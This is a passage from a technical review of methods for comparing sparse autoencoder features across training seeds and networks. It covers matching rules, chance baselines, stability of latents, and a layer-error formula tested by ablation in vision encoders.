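A few common tokens can also produce a high correlation between unrelated features. Suppose a feature for cats has logit weights of 10, 8, 3, 2 and −3 on "the", "of", "cat", "dog" and "law", and a feature for legal text has 10, 8, 0, −1 and 3. Their correlation is 0.73 because both features raise the logits of "the" and "of". Over the other three tokens, it is −0.92. If most features in a network raise the same common tokens, we can subtract each token's average logit weight over all features before computing the correlation. If we then compare only the tokens that each feature promotes most, we also remove most of the interference that lowered the score of the "pone" latents.

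The main danger with amplification is using too much. A large enough vector pushes the activations far outside their normal range, and the model may then fail in much the same way whatever the vector represents. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" and "hair" latents, the model repeated a word in both cases. Two unrelated features that both make the model's output incoherent will lower the probabilities of the same sensible words, so their effects will look similar.

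Using the same strength for both features doesn't solve this, because features differ in how much amplification they need. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the highest strength tested was too low for 2.7% of features at layer 20 of a model with 9 billion parameters, and for 46% at layer 36. Holding the size of the effect constant works better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the strength until the output differed from the original by a set amount of KL divergence, and did the same for the random features in their comparison. Random features can also provide a baseline for a similarity score. If the effects of A and B have a cosine of 0.6, but each has a cosine of 0.55 with equally large effects of random features, the match is hardly better than chance.

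Ablation needs such a control too, especially when it removes many features at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* ablated nine latents that appeared to support one task, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine latents that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Most of the drop therefore came from losing these particular latents, not from editing the layer.

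Ablating a feature can have a small effect because later layers compensate for its loss. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" in each of two networks. In the first network nothing replaces it, so ablation lowers the logit by 3. In the second, a later attention head adds 2.5 to compensate, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The error score for this logit alone is (3 − 0.5)² / 3², or 0.69, although both features make the same direct contribution.

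To separate a feature's direct effect on the output from the later layers' response, we can repeat the ablation while holding every later component at its output from the unedited run. The direct effect is the feature's activation times its logit weights, apart from the final normalisation. If two features have matching direct effects but different full effects, the later layers respond to them differently. We should compare direct effects to learn what a feature contributes, and full effects if we plan to remove it from the network.

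Two features can promote the same tokens in response to different things. The Anthropic researchers found one feature that responds mainly to letters in base64, a way of encoding data as text, and another that responds mainly to digits in it. The two promote largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits. They would appear similar if compared by the correlation of their logit weights or by amplifying each on a neutral prompt, because neither measure depends on when a feature is normally active.

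Comparing ablations on ordinary text largely solves this problem. Ablating a feature has no effect at tokens where it is inactive, so only tokens where both features are active can add to the numerator of the cosine. If two features promote the same words with equal strength, but only a tenth of each one's active tokens are shared, the cosine of their effects across all tokens will be about 0.1.

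## Pairing features and setting a chance baseline

To support a claim such as "40% of the features are common to both networks", researchers first score every feature in one network against every feature in the other. They then need a rule for pairing the features, a threshold above which a pair counts as a match, and an estimate of how many unrelated features would pass that threshold. Each of these can change the percentage.

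### Three ways to pair the same features

Suppose that networks A and B have three features each, with these activation similarities:

| | B1: French text | B2: French legal text | B3: chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: French text | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A2: French news | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3: chemistry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Best match takes the highest score in each row. A1 and A2 both get B1, A3 gets B3, and the average score is 0.8. If we start from network B and take the highest score in each column instead, the average is 0.73 and A2 has no partner.

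One-to-one assignment finds the pairing with the highest total score. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.1 and an average of 0.7. It doesn't pair the two features for French text, although their score is the highest in the table, because that would leave A2 with B2 and lower the total to 1.9. To find the best pairing, the Hungarian algorithm finds a number for each row and column such that no score exceeds the sum of its row's and column's numbers. In this table, 0.1, 0 and 0.3 work for the rows, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 for the columns. Every one-to-one pairing uses each row and column once, so its total can't exceed the sum of these six numbers, which is 2.1.

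Optimal transport lets a feature divide itself among several partners. Each feature in A has a weight to send, each feature in B has a weight to receive, and P_ij is the amount that goes from feature i to feature j. The method chooses the amounts that maximise

Σ_ij P_ij S_ij

where S_ij is the score of the pair. Suppose the weights reflect how active the features are, and are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in both networks. A1 then sends 0.3 to B1 and 0.2 to B2, A2 sends all its weight to B1, and A3 sends all its weight to B3. The score is 0.76. This is the only one of the three results that keeps most of A1 with B1 and still gives B2 a partner.

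*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) proposed a version for networks of different sizes in which all the features in a network have equal weight. If both networks have the same number of features, some optimal plan splits no feature's weight, so the result is the same as one-to-one assignment. Now suppose networks X and Y have three features each and nothing in common, while network Z has six features, a copy of each of theirs. Under best match, X and Y score 0 against each other, but each scores 1 against Z. A sufficiently wide network will look similar to almost anything by this measure. With soft matching, X and Z score 0.5, because each feature in X can send only half its weight to its copy.

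The choice of matching rule makes little difference for two SAEs of the same size on the same layer. Gerasimov and colleagues applied best match and the Hungarian algorithm to such SAEs, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8%. *Benchmarking Cross-Seed Feature Correspondence in Sparse Autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 submission they cite, compares cosine and optimal-transport methods by ablating the matched latents and substituting one for the other. These interventions are a better test than comparing average scores, because best match always averages at least as high as one-to-one assignment on the same table. Cao and colleagues use optimal transport only to score pairs of features, then choose partners by best match.

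### Splitting, composition and absorption

One-to-one pairing assumes that both sets divide the network's information into the same units. This assumption is especially doubtful for SAEs of different sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. They call a latent novel if it lowers the error, because it adds information that the smaller SAE lacks. Latents that raise the error are called reconstruction latents and duplicate information the smaller SAE already has.

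Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified latents by their highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE. Latents counted as novel if that cosine was below 0.7 in GPT-2 or below 0.4 in Gemma. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest SAE. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosines of about 0.3. The other 879 latents had at most 768 possible partners, so at least 111 had to share one.

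Some of this sharing comes from feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. But Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger SAEs that were similar to several latents in the smaller one. They explain this by composition. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

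To test whether large SAEs contain such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the explanations of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct explanation of the latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts captured only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so the latents are not simply sums of a few simpler ones.

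Composition also makes the threshold matter more. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, a latent that combines them equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent at a threshold of 0.7. A latent that combines three such directions equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though the smaller SAE already has all three. At the Gemma threshold of 0.4, equal combinations of up to six directions would count as reconstruction latents. In GPT-2, however, adding latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so most of them were probably not just combinations.

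Leask and colleagues handle unequal numbers of latents by matching groups. They connect two latents whenever their cosine similarity is above the threshold, then swap each connected group in the smaller SAE for its counterpart in the larger one. On average, the swaps improved reconstruction and left fewer latents active. Group matching can thus show that two SAEs represent the same information in different units, but it can't be used to transfer the explanation of a single latent from one SAE to the other.

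Absorption can make latents hard to match even between SAEs of the same size. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words beginning with L and another for the word "London". Both would normally be active on "London". The SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the L direction to the London latent and leaving the broad latent off for that word. The London latent has then absorbed part of the broad one. EleutherAI's post on seed similarity, citing Chanin and colleagues (2024) for the idea, suggests that SAEs trained from different seeds may differ because several such arrangements reduce the loss about equally well. Suppose L words come in ten equally common kinds, and the broad latent loses three of them in one SAE and a different three in another. Each broad latent is then active on seven kinds, four of which they share, so the cosine of their activations is 4/7, or 0.57, even if their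 decoder directions are identical.

### How often a latent reappears

Comparing two SAEs shows only whether a latent reappears in one other run. To estimate how likely each latent is to reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each token. The runs used the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. With one SAE as the reference, they computed for each latent i

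p_i = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose cosine with d_i is at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. This division is a useful simplification, but many latents fit neither category. In their main comparison of SAE types, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between. Another of their tables, for the same layer and number of latents, gives 45% stable, 8% unstable and 47% in between.

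The unstable latents had little effect on the network. Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of latents to zero and passed the reconstruction to the later layers, removing four unstable latents for every stable one. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the four-to-one ratio more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. But these results are averages over ordinary web text. An unstable latent could still matter a great deal on the rare texts that activate it, and those may be the texts a monitor is meant to detect.

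The two groups also responded to different kinds of text. Explanations of unstable latents mostly described spelling, such as words that start with "wr", while those of stable latents more often described phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

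The type of SAE made a considerable difference:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose's finding that L1 SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, rather than Song and colleagues' opposite finding. They also fit the view that dead latents caused the disagreement, since Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra term that revives dead latents. The L1 SAEs' greater stability came with worse reconstruction. JumpReLU partly avoided this trade-off, with fewer unstable latents than the TopK SAE with the same explained variance.

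The unstable share of the TopK SAEs fell at first with longer training, but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. It also varied between models and layers. In Gemma 2 2B it was between 0.5% and 4.2% for all three layers and dictionary sizes tested. In GPT-2 it reached 22% at layer 4, and in one Pythia-160M SAE with 65,536 latents it was 47%.

The researchers also tried to build a more stable SAE from the results of several runs. They pooled the decoder directions, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and trained the new SAE briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Scores on standard tests were mixed. For example, interpretability rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but the score for removing chosen concepts fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Some of the selected latents became less likely to reappear during the extra training, which suggests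 that less stable directions help reconstruction and aren't just noise.

### Different directions in the same subspace

Two SAEs can represent the same information without any matching latents. Suppose each has three latents spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the second set is rotated 60 degrees from the first. Each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other set is 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the whole plane.

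Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are like this. They used how evenly a group's directions are spread to measure how many dimensions the group effectively uses. Unstable latents used about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents in groups of the same size. The subspace of one SAE's unstable latents also captured another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as that second SAE's own subspace did. This overlap alone is modest evidence, because a random 450-dimensional subspace captures on average 59% of the squared length of any direction.

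Their other test is more convincing. They trained a simple classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on another SAE. It scored between about 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable, on a scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect. If a tenth of latents are unstable, labelling every latent unstable would score 0.18. The SAEs therefore place their unstable latents in similar regions, even though the individual directions differ.

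To show that a shared subspace can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80 features, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This may not be only because the SAEs chose different directions within the plane. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about 25% of the time, so if each SAE had put even ten latents at random angles in the plane, about 95% would have had a match. Either the SAEs had very few latents in the plane, or many of the latents also pointed partly out of it. The researchers say the experiment doesn't prove that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent in a real model.

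### Predicting stability from a single SAE

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single SAE. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then fitted a classifier to six properties of each latent, including neighbour crowding, which is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

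The classifier ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time. The figure was 81.6% using crowding alone and 61.0% using only how often the latent was active, while guessing would give 50%. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every SAE would have to find an isolated direction but would have more freedom in which directions to learn in a crowded region.

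A latent in a crowded region has many near neighbours, so it might pass the threshold by matching the wrong one. The researchers tested this by correlating the activations of matched latents over 1.3 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match and for the nearest neighbour in the same SAE. Agreement was higher for the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than for the most isolated tenth (0.87). The matches therefore seem to be real rather than just any nearby direction in a shared subspace. The test covered only stable latents, so shared subspaces could still explain the unstable ones.

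The labels make the task easier than it would be in practice because they leave out latents that reappeared in only one of the other two SAEs, which are probably the hardest to predict. Two comparisons are also too few to label any one latent reliably. A latent with a 50% chance of reappearing in each SAE will count as stable a quarter of the time. With five seeds instead of three, prediction from crowding alone improved from 81.2% to 85.7%. Cleaner labels may explain some of this improvement, but requiring agreement among more SAEs also excludes more intermediate cases.

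The classifier carried over well to larger Pythia models. On Pythia-160M it scored 84.6%, against 85.2% for a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the six properties to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, which raised its score to 77.2%. All the SAEs were trained on data in a fixed order, as in the study of 96 SAEs, so neither study tests whether the same latents would still appear if that order changed.

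### What each baseline rules out

A chance baseline repeats the comparison with one possible source of real agreement removed. The common ones remove different things:

| Baseline | What it can rule out | What can still produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Choosing the highest of many scores | A shared mean or shared starting weights |
| Rotated activations or directions | The arrangement of features within each network | Shared starting weights |
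| Shuffled partners or inputs | Scores that would be high for any pairing | Properties that usually occur together |
| Untrained network | Effects of the text, architecture and SAE training alone | The particular data on which the network trained |

Liu derived the score for random directions from the probability distribution of their cosines, and the formula agreed with simulations to within 0.03%. The baseline matters most in small layers. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.35, after one-to-one matching, between SAEs trained from different seeds on networks that solve physics equations. This would be well above chance in 768 dimensions, but 512 random directions in 64 dimensions would have an average best match of about 0.37.

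A score above the random-direction baseline is not enough to show that SAEs learned the same thing. In Liu's experiments, replacing dead latents during training briefly raised the average best cosine between SAEs to 0.888, before it fell below the level of SAEs trained without replacement. The peak was far above chance but came from the training procedure. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that longer training raised the agreement of decoder directions, while agreement of activations and effects lagged behind. It recommends reporting activation and effect agreement alongside the decoder score, each with its own baseline where possible.

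Rotation keeps more of the original structure. Gurnee and colleagues rotated a layer's activations, whereas Lim and colleagues rotated one SAE's decoder directions. This kept the angles between those directions but removed any correspondence with the other SAE, and no pair then reached 0.7. Lim and colleagues also labelled the best-matching rotated latents as stable, in the same proportion as before, and found that crowding predicted these labels no better than chance. Crowding's success in predicting the real labels therefore doesn't follow automatically from how densely the directions lie. But a random rotation also rotates any shared mean, so it can't detect matches that the mean produces. A rotation that keeps the mean's direction fixed would test for them.

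Shuffling partners in the French and chemistry table gives a baseline of 0.43, the average of its nine scores. One-to-one assignment scored 0.7, but it picks the best of six possible pairings, so it would score above average even on a table of random numbers. A fairer baseline comes from shuffling one network's inputs, recomputing the table and repeating the whole search, as Dravid and colleagues did for neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) chooses partners on one set of inputs and scores them on another, which also removes the advantage of pairs that scored well by chance.

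Untrained networks are a stricter control, because an SAE can find structure in them too. According to a summary of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap and colleagues (2025), SAEs for random transformers got almost the same interpretability and reconstruction scores as SAEs for trained ones. A random transformer's activations still depend on the words in the real text it receives, so a convincing explanation of a latent doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

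Stability across seeds distinguishes a trained model from a randomly initialised one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, across a wide range of thresholds. Text, architecture and SAE training are therefore not enough to produce the agreement found in the trained model.

A similar control randomises the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder was frozen at or near random values. The frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the network's behaviour, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Two decoders frozen at different random values would match only at chance, so good scores on these tests can't replace a comparison between seeds.

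### Why one threshold is not enough

Two quite different results can give the same share of matches at a single threshold. Suppose that in one pair of SAEs, half of the latents have a best cosine of 0.98 and half have 0.20, while in another pair half have 0.72 and half have 0.68. At a threshold of 0.7, both pairs share 50% of their latents. The shares at other thresholds tell them apart:

| Threshold | First pair | Second pair |
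|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% |

The baseline also depends on the threshold. Suppose a share s of latents passes, a share b of unrelated latents would pass by chance, and every latent with a true counterpart passes. The share with a true counterpart is then

(s − b) / (1 − b)

If 40% pass the threshold and the baseline is 10%, the corrected share is 33%. For decoder cosines above 0.7 in a wide layer, the baseline is practically zero, so the correction has almost no effect. At lower thresholds, or for correlations between rare features, the correction can change the result a lot.

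Lim and colleagues had this problem when they allowed 256 latents to be active at once. Only 3.4% of latents were stable, compared with 64% when 64 could be active. Over two-thirds of the latents were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable. To check whether 0.7 was too strict, they set a new threshold that 5% of unrelated latents would pass, and the share with a match rose to between 12.6% and 15%. Correcting for chance matches with the formula would reduce this to between 8% and 11%. The true figure is probably lower, because they calculated the threshold from the best of only several random latents, while a real search takes the best of 8,192.

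Plotting the share of matches at every threshold, alongside the same curve for the baseline, avoids having to choose a single threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues plotted the stable and unstable shares this way for several types of SAE. The stable share fell as the threshold rose, but the types stayed in the same order, so their ranking doesn't depend on the choice of 0.7. The percentages depend on both that choice and the requirement that a latent reappear in 95% of runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) similarly counts duplicate latents within a single SAE at four thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

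## When the three measures disagree

Two latents can have nearly the same direction and respond to nearly the same inputs, yet differ too much for one to replace the other. The small differences in direction and activation add up, and later layers can magnify the total. If both latents belong to the same layer, we can calculate exactly how the differences add up before later layers act on them.

### How direction and activation combine

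On input t, a latent with decoder direction d and activation z_t adds the vector z_t d to the reconstruction. Its match in another SAE adds z′_t d′. In his study of ablations across SAE seeds, Li compares these contributions by their squared distance, relative to the size of the first latent's contribution:

E = Σ_t ‖z_t d − z′_t d′‖² / Σ_t ‖z_t d‖²

Both directions have length one, so the squared distance on a single input is

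‖z_t d − z′_t d′‖² = z_t² + z′_t² − 2 z_t z′_t (d · d′)

Let c be the decoder cosine d · d′, ρ the cosine of the two lists of activations, and r the ratio of their sizes:

ρ = Σ_t z_t z′_t / (√(Σ_t z_t²) √(Σ_t z′_t²))

r = √(Σ_t z′_t²) / √(Σ_t z_t²)

If we add up the squared distances over all inputs and divide by Σ_t z_t², the three terms become 1, r² and −2crρ. The result, which Li calls the layer error, is

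E = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Li tolerates an error of up to 0.25, so the difference between the contributions can be at most half as large as the first contribution. If the latents are equally strong (r = 1), the error is 2(1 − cρ). With c = ρ = 0.9, the error is 0.38, which is too high, even though most researchers would call two latents the same if they saw only one of these cosines. With c = ρ = 0.95, the error is 0.195, which is within the limit.

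Changing the relative strength helps only a little. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². A pair can therefore pass only if cρ is at least √0.75, or about 0.87. At the common threshold of c = 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the activations match perfectly.

The formula works only if both directions are in the same space. For separately trained networks, we would first have to use an alignment map to map d into the other network's space. We would also have to put the two networks' activations on a common scale, because otherwise r would partly measure which network has larger activations overall.

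### Ablating matched latents in vision encoders

Li tested how often matched latents have the same effect on the output, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that divide an image into patches and produce a vector for each. He used three combinations of encoder, layer and SAE size, and trained five SAEs from different seeds for each combination. He sampled 128 latents from every SAE and used decoder cosine to match them one to one with latents in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per combination. Both SAEs in a pair always read the same layer of the same encoder, so the results don't show how well features match between separately trained networks.

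For each pair, Li ablated the two latents separately and recorded how each ablation changed the encoder's final output on 500 held-out images. He then computed the relative squared difference between the two changes, using the layer error formula with changes in the output in place of contributions to the layer. A pair passed if this output error was at most 0.25. In the table, a strong match is a pair whose decoder and encoder cosines are both above 0.7, which is similar to Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent.

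| | DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average active latents per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Strong matches, out of 2,560 pairs | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches that fail | 208 (41%) | 281 (21%) | 226 (11%) |

Every pair that passed was a strong match, but many strong matches failed, including 208 of 512 at DINOv2 layer 6. Part of the reason is that a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.8 counts as a strong match, even though its layer error must be at least 0.36.

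The reason the pass rate varies so much between settings is less clear. Li developed the test on DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 latents, where 41% of pairs passed. The rate rose to 70% with half as many latents and fell to 12% at layer 6. The SAEs at layer 6 also have far more latents active at once, and an edit there passes through six later layers instead of one, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The choice of tolerance doesn't explain the variation, since only 16% of pairs at layer 6 would pass even at a tolerance of 0.5.

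Unrelated latents almost never passed in the controls. Li matched latents with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. He also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. One of 2,560 pairs passed at DINOv2 layer 11 and none passed with SigLIP. He didn't run this control at DINOv2 layer 6. When he permuted the matches among trained latents, none of the 1,536 pairs in each setting passed.

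A latent might also fail because the other SAE divides the same information among several latents. Li tested this by replacing the single match with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE, with weights fitted on separate images. The number of passes rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852, so simple splitting explains few of the failures. But every sampled latent was active on at least 8 of the 500 test images, so the experiment provides little evidence about latents that are active less often.

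### Predicting the result without running the later layers

The ablation test is slow because it runs the later layers for every latent, so Li tried to predict its result with two faster rules. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25 on a separate set of 500 images. In three settings with 2,560 pairs each, the cosine rule was wrong on 57, 66 and 86 pairs, and the layer rule on 34, 23 and 34. Both rules do much better than a constant guess. At DINOv2 layer 6, for example, predicting that every pair fails would be wrong on 304 pairs.

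The cosine rule predicts an ablation's effect surprisingly well, given that it uses only weights. This is probably because each latent in these SAEs turns on independently of the others, so two latents with similar encoder vectors usually activate on similar inputs. The rule may work less well for TopK SAEs, in which a latent is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest.

Li then used parts of the layer error as separate rules. He fitted each rule's threshold on the development setting and counted its wrong predictions on 500 new images:

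| Rule | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Activation cosine ρ alone | 41 | 57 | 45 |
| Ratio of strengths r alone | 1,102 | 594 | 328 |
| Layer error without the decoder cosine (c set to 1) | 33 | 54 | 37 |
| Full layer error | 42 | 27 | 28 |

Activation similarity alone was better than the cosine rule in two settings and about equal in the third. Li had already matched the latents by decoder cosine, so this result doesn't show that directions are unnecessary. The full layer error was best in two settings, but leaving out the decoder cosine gave fewer errors at DINOv2 layer 6.

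Li fixed the tolerance, the cosine rule, and the random-decoder and random-vector controls before measuring the three settings. He added the layer rule, its separate parts and the permuted control after seeing the main results. On a second sample of latents, the layer rule again made fewer errors than the cosine rule (33, 32 and 38 against 58, 63 and 63). This makes it less likely that its advantage was due to chance, but the second sample came from the same SAEs and encoders.

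A low layer error doesn't guarantee a low output error. Li looked for clear exceptions by retesting, on a third set of images, eight pairs whose two errors had repeatedly fallen on opposite sides of the tolerance. For one pair at DINOv2 layer 11, the errors still clearly disagreed, with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. The error was already 0.408 just before the encoder's final normalisation, so most of the increase came from the last layer.

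A later layer can cause this. Suppose one latent contributes (1, 0) and its match contributes (0.9, 0.4). The layer error is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. If the next layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 1.6, the effects become (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.64). The error rises to 0.42 because the two latents differ mainly in the coordinate that the next layer amplifies.

Cases like this seem rare, but they matter for anyone editing a network, because accepting a bad match produces an edit with a different effect. Rejecting a good match only means that it goes unused. Li suggests screening pairs by layer error, then running the ablation test on the edits whose final effect matters. At DINOv2 layer 6, screening added 0.010 seconds per pair, compared with 1.081 seconds for the ablation test.

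### How this fits with earlier comparisons

Leask and colleagues found much closer agreement between decoder cosine and activation similarity. Among pairs of latents from their two smallest GPT-2 SAEs with decoder cosines above 0.5, the two measures were related with an R² of 0.87. They used decoder cosine to match latents because it takes less compute and reflects a latent's effect on the reconstruction. In one pair with a cosine of 0.99, both latents activated strongly on the same inputs and promoted similar tokens.

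This result is compatible with many failures in Li's test. R² measures how well a straight line predicts one measure from the other, not whether either is high enough for a replacement. Suppose activation similarity were always 0.8 times the decoder cosine. R² would be 1, but two latents with identical directions and equal strength would have a layer error of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. Even if the two measures were always equal, a pair at 0.9 would fail. Decoder cosine can therefore be useful for finding candidate matches, as Leask and colleagues used it, but it isn't enough to show that a match will work. In Li's experiment, pairs with higher decoder cosines also tended to have lower output errors.

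The earlier comparison of two separately trained one-layer transformers tested whether latents with similar activations also have similar logit weights. The two measures agreed well for some pairs. For example, a latent for DNA sequences and its match had an activation correlation of 0.92, and both most strongly promoted strings of nucleotides such as "AGT". The measures disagreed mainly over tokens that the transformers were unlikely to predict anyway.

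A one-layer transformer also has no later layers that could magnify a small difference between two latents, so activation similarity should predict effects better there than in a deeper network. All three studies fit the view that the measures usually agree about which pairs are similar, but often disagree about whether a particular pair is similar enough to use.

### Same inputs, different effects

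Two latents on one layer can activate identically and still add different vectors. If their directions are 60 degrees apart, then c = 0.5 and ρ = r = 1, so the layer error is 1. Ablating the matched latent would then approximate ablating the original no better than doing nothing. Such pairs can occur when two properties always appear together in the test inputs, or when two SAEs decompose the same activation into different sums of vectors.

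The measures can also disagree because the latents come from different layers. In the models that Arad and colleagues tested, latents that track the input tended to lie in earlier layers than latents with a clear effect on the output. An early-layer latent and a late-layer latent matched by their activations may both respond to the same word, even though only the later one directly promotes a recognisable set of tokens.

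A third possibility is that the effects hardly differ in practice, as with the two "pone" latents in the one-layer transformers.

For two latents on the same layer, the layer error and the ablation test together identify the cause:

| Layer error | Output error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Any difference in logit weights has little practical effect |
| Low | High | Later layers magnify a small difference |
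| High | High | The latents already differ in direction, activation or strength |
| High | Low | Later layers suppress most of the difference |

When the layer error is high, c, ρ and r show where the difference lies. To compare latents from separate networks, we can ablate each latent in its own network and compare how the output changes on inputs where both latents are active. If the changes are similar, a low correlation of logit weights is not a serious concern.

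The result also depends on which output we compare. Image classifiers often use a single vector for the whole image instead of one for each patch. When Li repeated the test on that vector, the overall pass rates barely changed, but the results for some pairs did. At DINOv2 layer 11 with 3,072 latents, 47 pairs passed on the full output but failed on the single vector, and 34 did the reverse. A test meant to guide edits to a classifier should therefore use the same vector that the classifier uses.

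### Same direction, different inputs

Li also tested artificial pairs with identical decoder directions but different encoders. To make them, he copied each SAE, kept the decoder directions in place, and moved the encoder vectors and constants to different latents. The decoder cosine between each latent and its counterpart in the copy was exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs he tested in each setting passed.

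Absorption can produce a milder version of the same problem. In the earlier example, two latents for words beginning with L had identical decoder directions but an activation cosine of 0.57. If their strengths are equal, the layer error is 2(1 − 0.57) = 0.86. The latents would fail as replacements for each other even though the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is 1.

Different activation thresholds can have a similar effect. One SAE may activate a latent on every mention of a court, while another has a much higher threshold and activates its version only on legal judgments. If the second latent never activates in the test, then r = 0 and the layer error is 1, whatever the directions are.

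To find the cause, we can run both latents on inputs that activate either one, then look at the inputs where only one is active. We compute the dot product of the inactive latent's encoder vector with the layer's activation and add the latent's encoder bias. If the result is just below the latent's activation threshold, the two latents probably detect the same thing with different thresholds. If it is far below, their encoders respond to different things. In a TopK SAE, we also check whether the inactive latent narrowly missed being among the k largest activations. If so, competition from other latents is the likely cause.

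Checking the sign of the decoder cosine is also important, since some scores use its absolute value. Two latents that activate identically but have opposite directions have a layer error of 4, because ablating one pushes the network the opposite way from ablating the other. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a misleading result in a small test model that came from ignoring the sign. The code for amplifying latents assumed that every match pointed the same way as the true feature. When a match pointed the opposite way, amplifying it pushed the output below zero, where the model's final function clips it to zero. The measured effect was exactly zero, so an active latent appeared to do nothing.
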